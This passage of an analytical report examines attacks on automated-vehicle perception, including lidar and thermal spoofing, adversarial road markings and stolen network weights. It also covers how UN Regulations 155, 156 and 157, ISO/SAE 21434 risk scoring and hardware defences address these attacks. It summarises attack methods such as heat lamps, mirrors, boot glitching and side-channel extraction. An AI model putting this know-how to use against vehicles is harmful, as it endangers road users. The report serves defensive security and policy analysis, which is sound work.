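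Two other papers from the research group behind the roadside study describe attacks on the way a vehicle uses lidar to work out its position. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, for three common localisation methods. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to city streets, where earlier versions often failed because the lidar had many distinctive features to compare. It also finds that a vehicle can detect the deception by checking the lidar's result against its motion sensors.

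An attacker may be able to fool a lidar with mirrors instead of a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to add or remove objects in a lidar's view, and reports that this led Autoware to drive dangerously.

Heat can interfere with thermal cameras, which some developers of automated vehicles use to detect people at night. In *The Heat is On* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues placed a cheap heat lamp near a pedestrian and drove towards the pedestrian at 40 km/h with three different thermal cameras. The detection software missed the pedestrian in at least 93% of images from two of the cameras. It missed 43% to 78% of the time with the third, depending on the software used. In other tests, the lamp left a ghost image that the software detected as a person, sometimes minutes after the exposure had ended.

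The attacker does not need to know anything about the detection network. They do need to know something about the camera, which may be in the maker's data sheet. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used detection networks they had adapted themselves, so their results do not give a failure rate for any production car. They developed corrections to the camera's image processing that restored detection of a pedestrian beside the lamp to at least 96%.

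Aaryan and Zhou cite an even simpler attack, in which boards of light bulbs costing about $5 reduced an infrared detector's average precision by 34.5% in recorded video. They list testing on real automotive systems as an open problem. None of the lidar or thermal experiments described here attacked the complete perception system of a car on sale. The sign study, presented at a conference in February 2025, is the broadest test described here on cars on sale.

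These attacks show that a car can be attacked even if its network's weights are protected. An attacker willing to bring equipment to a particular stretch of road has little need for a copy of the network. But a laser has to track each car, and its operator can be caught with it. A marking on the road needs no power or operator and may mislead every passing car that runs the same network. A copied network is most useful for designing cheap, unattended attacks like this.

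### Can the driver simply override?

In a reply included in the online summary of Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, Tesla called the lane attack "not a real-world concern", saying that a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. Tesla gave Jing and colleagues a similar answer. It confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and did not mention any plan for a fix.

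Jing and colleagues object that the driver would not have time to react. They calculate that the car moved 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, while drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. This seems too pessimistic. At 40 km/h a car covers only 10.2 metres in 0.918 seconds, so to move 5.1 metres sideways it would have to point 30 degrees off course the whole time. A real car has to turn first, which gives an alert driver longer to grab the wheel. Their other objection, that people pay less attention when the car is steering itself, is more convincing.

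Tesla's reply is therefore somewhat persuasive for a Level 2 car. It is much less persuasive at Level 3, because the driver may be reading, and nothing prompts the software to issue a takeover request when the network detects a false lane with high confidence.

The operating conditions of Level 3 systems limit the harm. Both Tesla demonstrations took place at junctions, where the real lane markings stopped and the oncoming lane lay straight ahead. UN Regulation No. 157 restricts Level 3 systems to divided roads, where a car following a false lane would be more likely to hit a barrier or a vehicle beside it than to meet traffic head-on. Attacks that hide STOP signs are also irrelevant on motorways, which don't have them.

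Low speed and dense traffic also reduce the danger. A car at 60 km/h has less than a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 130 km/h, and in a traffic jam the surrounding vehicles hide much of the road surface where an attacker could place a marking. These protections weaken as manufacturers extend their systems to 130 km/h and to more kinds of road.

Using several types of sensor can also help. In the Tesla experiments, the car steered by the camera's lane detection alone. A car with a detailed map and precise positioning could notice that a lane leads where no lane exists, and radar or lidar could still detect the barrier at its end. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on sensors, traces how hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision. One condition is that the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines data from its sensors.

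The protection a second sensor gives depends on how the software resolves disagreements between the two. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide a real obstacle, but only one sensor to create a false obstacle. Sudden braking for a lorry that isn't there could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, false obstacles are harder to create, but real ones are easier to hide.

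Attacking one sensor can also cause errors in a network that combines several. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that merged thermal and ordinary camera images, and the heat lamp reduced their average precision by 45%. False shapes in the thermal image alone caused false detections up to 98% of the time in one network and up to 91% in the other. In these cases the ordinary camera was working correctly, but the network gave too much weight to the thermal camera.

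### Trade secrets and independent tests

An attacker may copy a network to make money rather than to cause a crash. Lekkala and colleagues warn that someone could copy a valuable network and sell its use cheaply, at the expense of the company that paid for the data and training. They don't estimate the loss. A competing carmaker could not install the copy unchanged, because its cameras, camera positions and chips would probably differ. But it could use the copy to label its own recordings and train a new network on the results. That would save much of the cost of labelling and might be hard to prove afterwards.

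The same access can also serve the public. The Tencent team examined the Autopilot software and found a design weakness: the car did not reject a lane leading into oncoming traffic. Researchers with a copy of a Level 3 network could measure how often it misses each kind of stationary lorry, and repeat the test after each update. An outsider with only a car would need years of driving to collect such figures.

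A list of lorries that a network misses would be as useful to an attacker as to an engineer, so researchers have to decide whom to tell and when. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars and agreed not to name the models. The manufacturer of the car that misses altered STOP signs can therefore fix it, but drivers cannot tell from the published study whether they own that model.

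## Do the safety and security rules cover theft of the network?

The rules require most manufacturers to consider theft of their software, but not to work out how a thief could use a stolen perception network against other cars. UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, lists extraction of proprietary software and of cryptographic keys among the threats that every applicant must assess. Each manufacturer decides how seriously to take these threats through its own threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), and the usual method can give the same theft either the lowest or the highest possible risk value.

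### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation No. 155

The European Union has applied UN Regulation No. 155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A Level 3 car needs approval under both No. 155 and No. 157, the automated driving regulation, because No. 157 requires manufacturers to show that the system is protected against cyberattack by complying with No. 155. The United States has no equivalent approval, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

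The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires two checks. The authority first examines the manufacturer's cyber security management system, meaning its processes for finding, rating and treating risks from development until the last car of that type leaves the road. A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority then assesses the vehicle type by reading the manufacturer's risk assessment and testing a sample of the protections, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated high. It may therefore never test the protection against a risk that the manufacturer rated low.

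After approval, the manufacturer must watch for attacks, keep its risk assessment current and report to the authority at least once a year. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, VCA, calls this an audit-based approach, very different from conventional vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British co-chair of the drafting group told a UN working party in June 2019 that the group did not aim to specify technical solutions or to prevent every kind of incident.

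### Which kinds of copying the threat list covers

An annex to No. 155 lists about 70 example threats and matches them with mitigations, most of which are a single sentence long. The table compares the ways of copying a network with the closest entries in the annex.

| Way of copying the network | Closest threat in the annex | Mitigation it names |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored file | Extraction of proprietary software ("product piracy") | Access control |
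| Obtaining the key that decrypts the weights | Extraction of cryptographic keys | Secure key storage, for example in security modules |
| Breaking into the manufacturer's servers | Unauthorised access to back-end servers, or abuse by staff | Security controls on those servers |
| Intercepting an update | Interception of information | Protection of confidential data sent to or from the car |
| Measuring signals from the chip | No clear match | None specific |
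| Training a stand-in on the network's outputs | No clear match | None specific |

Network weights should count as software under No. 155, although the regulation does not define the term. Its annex puts piracy under the heading "Extraction of vehicle data/code", and No. 156, the companion regulation on updates, defines software to include digital data as well as instructions.

A manufacturer must still assess the risks in the two gaps at the bottom of the table, because it must assess "any other relevant risk". The annex mentions "interfering radiations", but as a threat to communications. The matching mitigation covers data in transmission, whereas a chip that leaks information while it calculates is not transmitting it intentionally.

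Detection is a bigger weakness. UN Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. This works against an intruder who gets into a connected car, but the manufacturer receives no logs when an owner works on a disconnected driving computer at home.

The annex also lists attacks on perception, including interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect. It gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, for which the mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. That makes sense for a gearbox, but someone can put a sticker on a public road without accessing the car. Comparing data from several sources, which the annex suggests for a different threat, is more useful.

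### Software updates and China's standard

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates. They must record which software each car runs, check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved, and protect the update's authenticity and integrity. These protections stop an attacker from installing a false network, but they don't keep the network in an update confidential. Regulation No. 155 covers confidentiality in transit.

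China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and types approved earlier have until 2028 to comply. Like No. 155, it includes an audit of the company's management system, but it also sets technical requirements for the vehicle, with a test for each. The car must protect stored secret keys from unauthorised access. For other critical data, such as braking parameters and airbag thresholds, the standard requires protection against unauthorised change or deletion, but not against copying. It therefore covers theft of the secret key protecting a network more clearly than theft of the weights.

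### A worked TARA

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the engineering standard that manufacturers generally follow to meet No. 155. In June 2022 the UN updated its interpretation of No. 155 to reflect the finished standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a TARA under this standard, engineers choose an asset, describe the damage that compromising it would cause, and trace the ways an attacker could do so. They rate the impact and feasibility, combine them into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

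The asset here is the network's weights, and the property to protect is their confidentiality. An annex to the standard gives an example scale for rating an attack's feasibility, based on "attack potential". Engineers score five factors and add up the points. A higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
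| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 makes the feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

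The BarraCUDA attack inferred part of a network from the electromagnetic signals of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer. Recording and lining up the signals took about 12 days. Analysing 9,564 parameters at six minutes each would take one machine another 40 days, so the time scores 17. The work needed an expert (6) with specialised measuring equipment (4). The network's design was public and access to the device was unlimited, so both factors score 0. The total is 27, which rates the attack's feasibility as very low.

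With ten machines, the analysis would take four days instead of 40, and the whole job would fit into a month. The time score would drop from 17 to 4 and the total to 14, raising the rating two levels to medium. Both totals exclude the time spent inventing the method. Under the standard, that time counts for the first attacker, but anyone who follows the published description can skip most of it.

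The next table adds two more cases. In the first, an attacker copies a complete production network, which would require months of computing, experts in several fields and knowledge of the network's unpublished structure. In the second, somebody has already leaked the weights, and an expert uses them to design a misleading road marking in less than a month on ordinary computers. The scores are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones.

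| Factor | Jetson result, one machine | Jetson result, ten machines | Complete production network | Road marking designed with leaked weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 36 | 11 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Very low | High |

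The risk value also depends on impact, which ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to rate for road users in terms of safety, money, the car's operation and privacy. Copying weights on a workbench harms no road user, so an engineer can rate all four as negligible. In the standard's example matrix, a negligible impact gives a risk value of 1, the lowest, however easy the attack is. The company may add its own commercial losses as another category. No. 155 defines risk more broadly, to include harm "to the organization".

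If the engineer instead considers that the copy could be used to design a marking that steers cars into a barrier, the safety impact is severe. The example matrix then gives a risk value of 2 if the feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high. The value therefore depends on whether the team connects the theft with a later crash, and on whether it rates feasibility for the first thief or for the people who later receive the copy.

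### One theft, many cars

The scale works well for an attack that someone must repeat on every car. If an expert needs three months to break into one car, breaking into a thousand takes far longer, and the score reflects that difficulty. But a network needs to be extracted only once for the whole fleet. A single well-funded group could carry out a 36-point attack and publish the weights, after which anyone else would need only an 11-point attack.

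The example safety scale in ISO/SAE 21434 does not reflect the size of the fleet either. Its top category is life-threatening or fatal injury, whether the attack endangers one car or a hundred thousand. EVITA, an earlier European research project on vehicle security, reserved its highest severity class for attacks that could kill people in several vehicles. A manufacturer can adopt such a scale, since the one in the standard is only an example.

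Recovery is also harder than after most data thefts. A company can replace a stolen password within minutes and a stolen encryption key with an update, but neither step removes the thief's copy of the weights. To make the copy obsolete, the manufacturer has to retrain the network enough that attacks designed on the old one no longer work, and then repeat the validation. Some attacks may still work on the new version.

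### An attacker does not respect independence

The security team classes theft of the network as a commercial loss, and the safety engineers' standard, ISO 21448, does not cover deliberate attacks. It treats a missed lorry as the result of conditions that the car meets with some frequency. Both teams can therefore follow their own standards correctly while each leaves attacks designed on a stolen copy to the other.

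The omission matters most where a safety case relies on several sensors. In the earlier example, the camera and lidar each missed one object in 10,000, so if they failed independently, both would miss the same object once in 100 million encounters. If an attacker makes an object that fools both sensors half the time, and cars meet it in one encounter out of a million, the attack alone causes a double miss once in 2 million encounters, 50 times the rate in the safety case. Tests on ordinary roads would not have revealed this risk.

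Researchers have built attacks of this kind, and Gupta and Passerone (2026) survey several in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. One uses a single patch to hide a pedestrian from both ordinary and infrared detectors. Another, the "frustum attack", adds false lidar data that stay consistent with the camera image, so comparing the two sensors does not expose them. Its developers tested it on three lidar-only detectors and on five models that combine camera and lidar in three ways. Gupta and Passerone also list model extraction and side channels among eight types of attack on vehicle vision.

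These attacks were on research systems, and fooling a production car's sensors together is probably much harder than fooling just one of them. Still, the allowance a safety case should make for sensors failing together from a shared cause is based on accidental problems with weather, calibration and software. It does not account for how often somebody will try to deceive the car, which can jump from zero to several times a week once a working attack design is public.

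### Joining the two arguments

The simplest proposal is for the functional safety and cybersecurity teams to talk to each other. ISO 26262 has required companies to maintain communication channels between the two since 2018. Companies can easily meet this requirement on paper, and it doesn't specify what the teams should tell each other.

In SAHARA, a method that Macher and colleagues published in 2015, engineers rate each security threat by the resources and know-how an attacker needs and by how critical the result would be. They then pass the threats that could endanger people to the safety team for its hazard analysis. This works for an attack with an obvious danger, such as one that applies the brakes. The security team would pass on the theft of the network's weights only if it had already recognised that the theft could endanger someone, and it is in doubt whether the team would recognise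 this.

Another approach is "security-informed safety", which Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud argued for in 2013. Analysts ask how an attacker could make each claim in a safety case false. The British Standards Institution applied the idea to connected vehicles in a 2018 code of practice, PAS 11281.

A safety case might claim that the network detects the required share of stationary vehicles at 100 metres. An analyst would object that someone with a copy of the network could design a pattern that hides the back of a lorry from it. The engineers could use their own weights to search for such patterns and measure whether radar and lidar still detect the vehicle. Or they could argue that nobody else has the weights. The safety case would then have to state the secrecy of the weights as an assumption, with the TARA as evidence for it, and the manufacturer would have to revise the argument if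 the weights leaked.

This last approach seems the best of the three for a perception network, because it does not depend on the security team foreseeing a crash. However, a safety case requires an estimate of how often a dangerous event will happen, while a TARA produces only a rating such as "low", and there is no sound way to convert that rating into attacks per billion kilometres. None of the three methods solves this problem. The combined argument can establish what happens if an attack occurs, but the likelihood of an attack remains a matter of judgement.

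### How manufacturers and authorities apply the rules

The best evidence on practice comes from interviews with 15 automotive security experts in *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles* (Jing, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the lead researcher of the Tesla road-sticker study. The experts found the regulations' threat scenarios too narrow to give adequate guidance, and said ISO/SAE 21434 provides only a high-level framework for a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Doing the analysis without automated tools was often very inefficient.

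Jing responded with a database of 119 threats and with CarVal, a program that finds possible attack paths through a car's internal network and calculates their risk. Jing's team then used such paths to attack five real cars, starting from places like the built-in web browser, the official phone app and the manufacturer's server. Four of the five paths gave the team control of vehicle functions, and the other gave it full privileges on computers inside the car. The team was not trying to copy a perception network in any of the attacks, although full privileges could be a first step towards doing so.

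Fifteen interviews are too few to show what is typical, and they took place before No. 155 applied to every new car in the EU, so practice may have improved since. But the complaint about narrow scenarios is consistent with the annex, where the entry on software theft is one line about piracy.

Authorities also have room for judgement. No. 155 requires them to share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels with one another before granting a first approval. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) did so in a document describing its procedure, which includes an on-site audit and a matrix for checking compliance. At present, one authority can certify a company's management system while another approves its car. In May 2026 France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority should do both, so that it can assess the system and the car together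 (GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among the year's amendments).

The duties in No. 155 continue after production ends, for as long as cars of that type are in use, so they bear directly on the discontinued Level 3 systems. Germany asked what the legal basis for these duties is, and what happens to safety if the manufacturer no longer exists. Mercedes-Benz and BMW are in no danger of closing, but if a start-up failed, its networks would remain in customers' cars with nobody watching for attacks.

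### What UN Regulation No. 185 adds

The new regulation on automated driving relies largely on existing security rules. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by Autocrypt, which sells vehicle security testing, describes cybersecurity in the new framework as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with UN Regulations Nos. 155 and 156. The summary mentions no separate duty to keep a network's weights secret.

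The accompanying guidance could matter more. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would change the description of the cybersecurity incidents that manufacturers must report from "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" to any identified cybersecurity threat to such an ECU. An ECU is an electronic control unit, such as the driving computer. Under the new wording, a conference talk on how to extract the keys from a driving computer would probably be reportable even if no customer's car had been attacked. Theft of the network's weights from a development server might not be, because it involves no control unit.

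### Do existing processes suffice?

Manufacturers have a good case against a special rule on stolen networks. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires an exhaustive risk assessment, continual monitoring and proportionate protection, and an authority must refuse approval if these are missing. A more detailed technical rule might achieve little. If it had required encrypted weights, Tesla would have complied, and the Berlin researchers would still have been able to extract the key.

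The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made a general form of this argument in its comments on the global regulation for automated driving. It wants regulators to set the safety objective and let each manufacturer decide how to meet it, to build on existing industry standards, and to avoid duplicate reporting. It also warned that the regulation could put confidential business information at risk. That concern is reasonable here because design details could be stolen from any authority that holds them. No. 155 partly addresses this concern by letting the manufacturer keep supporting material itself, provided that inspectors can see it.

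The argument holds for protecting the weights but not for the link between theft and safety. A manufacturer can list software piracy, name access control as the mitigation, rate the risk as 1 and pass, while assuming in its safety case that sensors fail independently. An authority that tests mainly the high-rated risks has little reason to notice. To close this gap, the assessor would have to ask whether the TARA includes an attack on other cars by someone who holds a copy of the network, and whether the safety case depends on nobody having one. Either the interpretation document for No. 155 or the guidance for No. 185 could include these questions without prescribing any technology.

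## How can the network be protected without closing it to inspection?

A manufacturer can make its perception network much harder to copy, but no known defence makes copying impossible, and most defences also keep out independent researchers who might find the network's faults. It is sounder to guard the weights as a trade secret while designing the car to stay safe if they leak. Such a car is also easier to open to inspection, because its safety doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret.

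### What each defence stops and costs

Two surveys from 2024 collect evidence on the defences. One, by Potluri and Koushanfar, covers protection built into chips. The other, by Nayan and colleagues, covers phones and other small devices. Neither focuses on cars, so their figures are only a rough guide to the overhead in a driving computer.

| Defence | What it stops | What can defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
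| Secure start-up | Unapproved software that reads out keys | Physical tampering during start-up | Extra checks at each start |
| Encrypted weights | Copying a usable file from storage | Theft of the key, or reading the weights once decrypted | Decryption time |
| Keys held in hardware | Software that looks for the key in memory | Attacks on the key hardware itself | Needs a suitable chip |
| Decryption only inside the accelerator | Reading the weights from working memory | Theft of the key, side channels | In one design, 3–25% more time, 6.4% more chip area and 9.6% more power |
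| Separate keys for each car | Using one car's key on another car's files | Extracting the shared weights from any one car | Managing millions of keys |
| Tamper resistance | Opening or disturbing the chip | Better equipment and more patience | Extra parts and false alarms |
| Masking | Inferring weights from a side channel | More advanced measurements | In six of seven designs, more than double the time, chip area or power |
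| Shuffling | Simple side-channel attacks | Many more recordings | In one design, 0.6% more time, 2.5% more chip area and 3.3% more power |
| Watermark or fingerprint | Nothing, but it helps identify a copy | Keeping the copy private | Negligible in two designs |

The best public evidence on secure start-up in cars is the attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer by Kühnapfel and colleagues in Berlin. Once the equipment was ready, they succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts on the one chip they measured, or about once every six seconds. Sensors that stop the start-up after a sudden disturbance might have made this much harder. But a car's power supply also fluctuates in normal use, and a false alarm could leave the owner stranded.

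Encryption has a similar record on phones. Nayan and colleagues describe a 2019 study that extracted 211 networks from Android apps and found that only 19.2% were encrypted. Researchers later recovered networks protected by three layers of encryption, because the phone had to decrypt them into working memory before using them. Decrypting the weights only inside the accelerator, as Tesla does, prevents this attack.

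A manufacturer whose accelerator has no protected memory could run the network in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor. Potluri and Koushanfar report that this makes a network about ten times slower, or about twice as slow if only part of it runs there. Suppose a camera captures 30 images a second and the network normally takes 25 milliseconds to process each one. If it took 250 milliseconds, it could process only four images a second, and a car at 130 km/h would travel another 8 metres before each result was ready. If it took 50 milliseconds, it would still be too slow to process every image, because they arrive 33 milliseconds apart.

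### Hiding the calculation

Masking counters attackers who know the network's input and infer a weight from the chip's signals. The chip splits each input *x* into two random shares and multiplies them separately by the weight *w*:

*wx* = *wr* + *w*(*x* − *r*),

where *r* is a fresh random number. With a weight of 5, an input of 3 and an *r* of 10, the chip calculates 50 and −35, which add up to 15. Next time *r* might be −4, and the chip would calculate −20 and 35. The attacker doesn't know *r*, so they cannot predict either result and compare it with the signal.

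The chip now has to multiply twice and generate random numbers. It also can't apply a ReLU to each share separately. If an input of 3 is split into 10 and −7, the ReLU turns the shares into 10 and 0, which add up to 10 instead of 3. Computing the ReLU correctly takes extra circuits. One masked accelerator in Potluri and Koushanfar's survey took 1.4 times as long as an unprotected one and used 1.64 times the chip area and 5.5 times the power.

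Shuffling adds less overhead, but it delays an attack rather than preventing it. The chip performs the same multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which signal belongs to which weight. If a given multiplication can happen at any of 16 moments, a simple attack needs roughly 16², or 256, times as many recordings, and ten days of recording would become seven years. An attacker who adds up the signals from all 16 moments needs only about 16 times as many, which would take 160 days. Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson computers despite a milder form of the same problem, since those computers don't run their parallel calculations at fixed times.

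Potluri and Koushanfar conclude that most of the defences they reviewed reduce speed too much or take up too much chip area, and that most studies did not measure area and power. Nayan and colleagues knew of no industry defence against side channels on devices. A carmaker would presumably improve its key storage first, since stealing a key is the easier attack.

### Identifying copies and misleading copiers

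A fingerprint helps an owner prove that a rival's network is a copy. In one method that Potluri and Koushanfar describe, the owner records inputs close to the border between two of the network's labels, where an independently trained network would often answer differently. If the suspect network gives the same answers as the owner's, it is probably a copy. This evidence may help in court against a competitor, but not against somebody who uses a copy at home to design a misleading road marking.

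Another group of defences slightly distorts the network's outputs so that a stand-in trained on them is less accurate. Nayan and colleagues cite a method that reduced the stand-in's accuracy by up to 65% but made the original 1–2% less accurate. A carmaker could hardly accept that loss in the detections the car uses for braking. It could instead distort only the copy sent to the dashboard or the diagnostic port, but investigators and researchers would then receive false data too.

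### Why secrecy cannot carry the safety argument

Cars often stay on the road for well over a decade with their original chips, while attack methods improve. Even a small annual risk that somebody publishes a fleet's weights adds up over that time. Nobody knows the true figure, but if it were 5% a year, the chance of this happening at least once in 15 years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

A manufacturer can send a retrained network to its cars remotely, but to fix a flawed chip it has to replace hardware in each car. The weakness that Katze found in Nvidia's Tegra X2 is permanent, and Tesla had already used that chip in its cars. If replacing a driving computer cost €1,000, doing so in 100,000 cars would cost €100 million, and some owners would never bring their cars in. Anyone could use the flaw to extract each retrained network from any car that still had the old chip.

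Secrecy still helps because it reduces the number of people who can prepare an attack and gives the manufacturer time. But a safety case shouldn't rely on it, so it should assume the attacker has the network's weights. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the 19th century: a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

### How well do networks withstand an attacker with the weights?

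Perception networks are still far from meeting that standard. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack their own network and train it to give the right answers for the altered images. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported one of the best results on a standard set of small images. Their network classified about 94% of ordinary images correctly, but only about 74% when an attacker with the weights could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a 256-step scale.

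Stickers are a more realistic threat on roads. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, covers part of the image with a mask and repeats the classification with the mask in many positions. At least one position hides the whole sticker, and the software compares the results to choose a final label. For 62.1% of the photographs in a large test collection, the researchers could prove that no square patch covering 2% of the image would change the correct answer, whatever the attacker knew. The method needs dozens of runs of the network for each image, which is a lot for a car that receives 30 images a second. It also labels whole photographs, which is easier than finding a distant lorry.

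Adding a second sensor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2021, Cao and colleagues used their access to a camera network and a lidar network to design shapes for objects, such as traffic cones, that both networks would miss. They succeeded more than 90% of the time. They tested research systems and an open-source driving platform, not a car on sale, but the experiment shows that an attacker with the weights can defeat two different sensors with one object.

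The car therefore needs some checks that don't depend on a network recognising the object, such as comparison with radar and a map, or a rule against any path into oncoming traffic. An attacker may defeat one of these checks too, but knowing the network's weights helps them much less.

A manufacturer can measure the combined effect because it has better access to its network than any thief. Its engineers can use the weights to design the most effective markings they can, place them on a test track and record how often the whole car brakes or steers correctly. The manufacturer could then state in the safety case, for example, that none of the tested markings under a metre wide made the car leave its lane. That statement remains true after a leak, though someone else may later find a more effective marking.

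### The dispute over access

Independent researchers could help find such weaknesses, but better protection makes their work harder. After breaking into Tesla's Autopilot computer, Kühnapfel and colleagues concluded that "the window for 3rd party analysis is closing". Fixing the weakness they used would block them as well as thieves.

Official assessors don't necessarily look inside the network either. In *Autonomous driving in fast lane* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), Sun Hang, chief engineer at the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, says that vehicles with embedded AI are treated as "black boxes" and assessed against basic safety requirements. The two Chinese Level 3 cars did go through several stages of evaluation, including product testing and a final review.

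There is a good reason for this approach, since nobody can judge a car's safety by reading 25 million weights. But assessors could use the weights to search efficiently for dangerous images, just as an attacker would. If they can only test the network as a black box, they are mostly limited to situations they have already thought of.

### What outsiders can check about Tesla's system

The dispute over Tesla's EU approval concerns a Level 2 system, but it shows how much of the evidence stays hidden. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026. The system, which Tesla now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, needed an exemption because it doesn't fit the existing rules. Tesla has published a summary of its evidence, *Article 39*, so outsiders can at least examine its methods.

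In that summary, Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with the system, depending on road type, than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the situations were. Suppose the system and human drivers are equally safe, with one collision per million miles in easy conditions and four in difficult ones. If 90% of the system's miles are easy but only half of the human miles are, the overall rates are 1.3 for the system and 2.5 for humans, so the system appears 48% safer. Comparing similar roads, as Tesla does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

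Tesla's engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. That is about half the 1.6 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires to show that a system matches American drivers' rate of reported crashes. In separate tests on fixed routes, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77, none of which Tesla counted as safety-critical. Tesla argues against judging the system by its manoeuvres alone, because the supervising driver is part of the safety design. That is fair at Level 2, but it means these figures could not support a Level 3 approval.

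Outsiders know much less about RDW's own tests. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW said it had tested extensively on tracks and public roads, but did not specify how it measured safety. RDW said releasing such details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had pressed it for confidentiality since late 2024. A Chinese summary of the investigation, IT之家's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), adds that RDW called the secrecy its own decision and that six other European regulators also refused to publish test data. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, said the public interest required RDW to publish its tests and analysis.

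The public can't tell whether a regulator has resisted pressure. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). Researchers also called the American safety figures that Tesla gave Swedish and Dutch regulators misleading, according to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026). One problem was that Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags went off with national figures that included minor crashes. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (*Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, NL Times, 2026) and said it had not relied on the figures.

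The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, sent RDW nine questions and attached them to its letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). Among other things, ETSC asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and how RDW had dealt with an American investigation into whether the system detects when glare or another problem impairs its cameras. Both questions concern perception, and RDW could answer them without revealing any of the network's weights.

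Outsiders have been more effective where they could see the car's behaviour. Tesla's system let drivers set a margin by which the car could exceed the speed limit. Anyone could compare this function with the published rules, as ETSC did in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the function (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*). In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). No outsider could similarly check how often the network misses a pedestrian.

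By 5 December 2026, the EU's member states had not yet voted on Tesla's assisted-driving system. The Commission had postponed the committee's meeting to 15 December (Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026)), and the draft agenda mentioned only a "possible vote". Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026)). Germany's transport minister supports approval (Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026)), and Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France would vote in favour. The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval (Jakobi's *Tesla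 Assisted Driving*).

### Ways to inspect a network without publishing it

Accredited assessors could examine the weights in confidence, on the manufacturer's premises if necessary. They would be best placed to search for rare failures, and the manufacturer would risk little. But the public would have to trust them, as it now has to trust RDW. Publishing the assessors' methods, test conditions and failure rates would help, and would not let a competitor rebuild the network.

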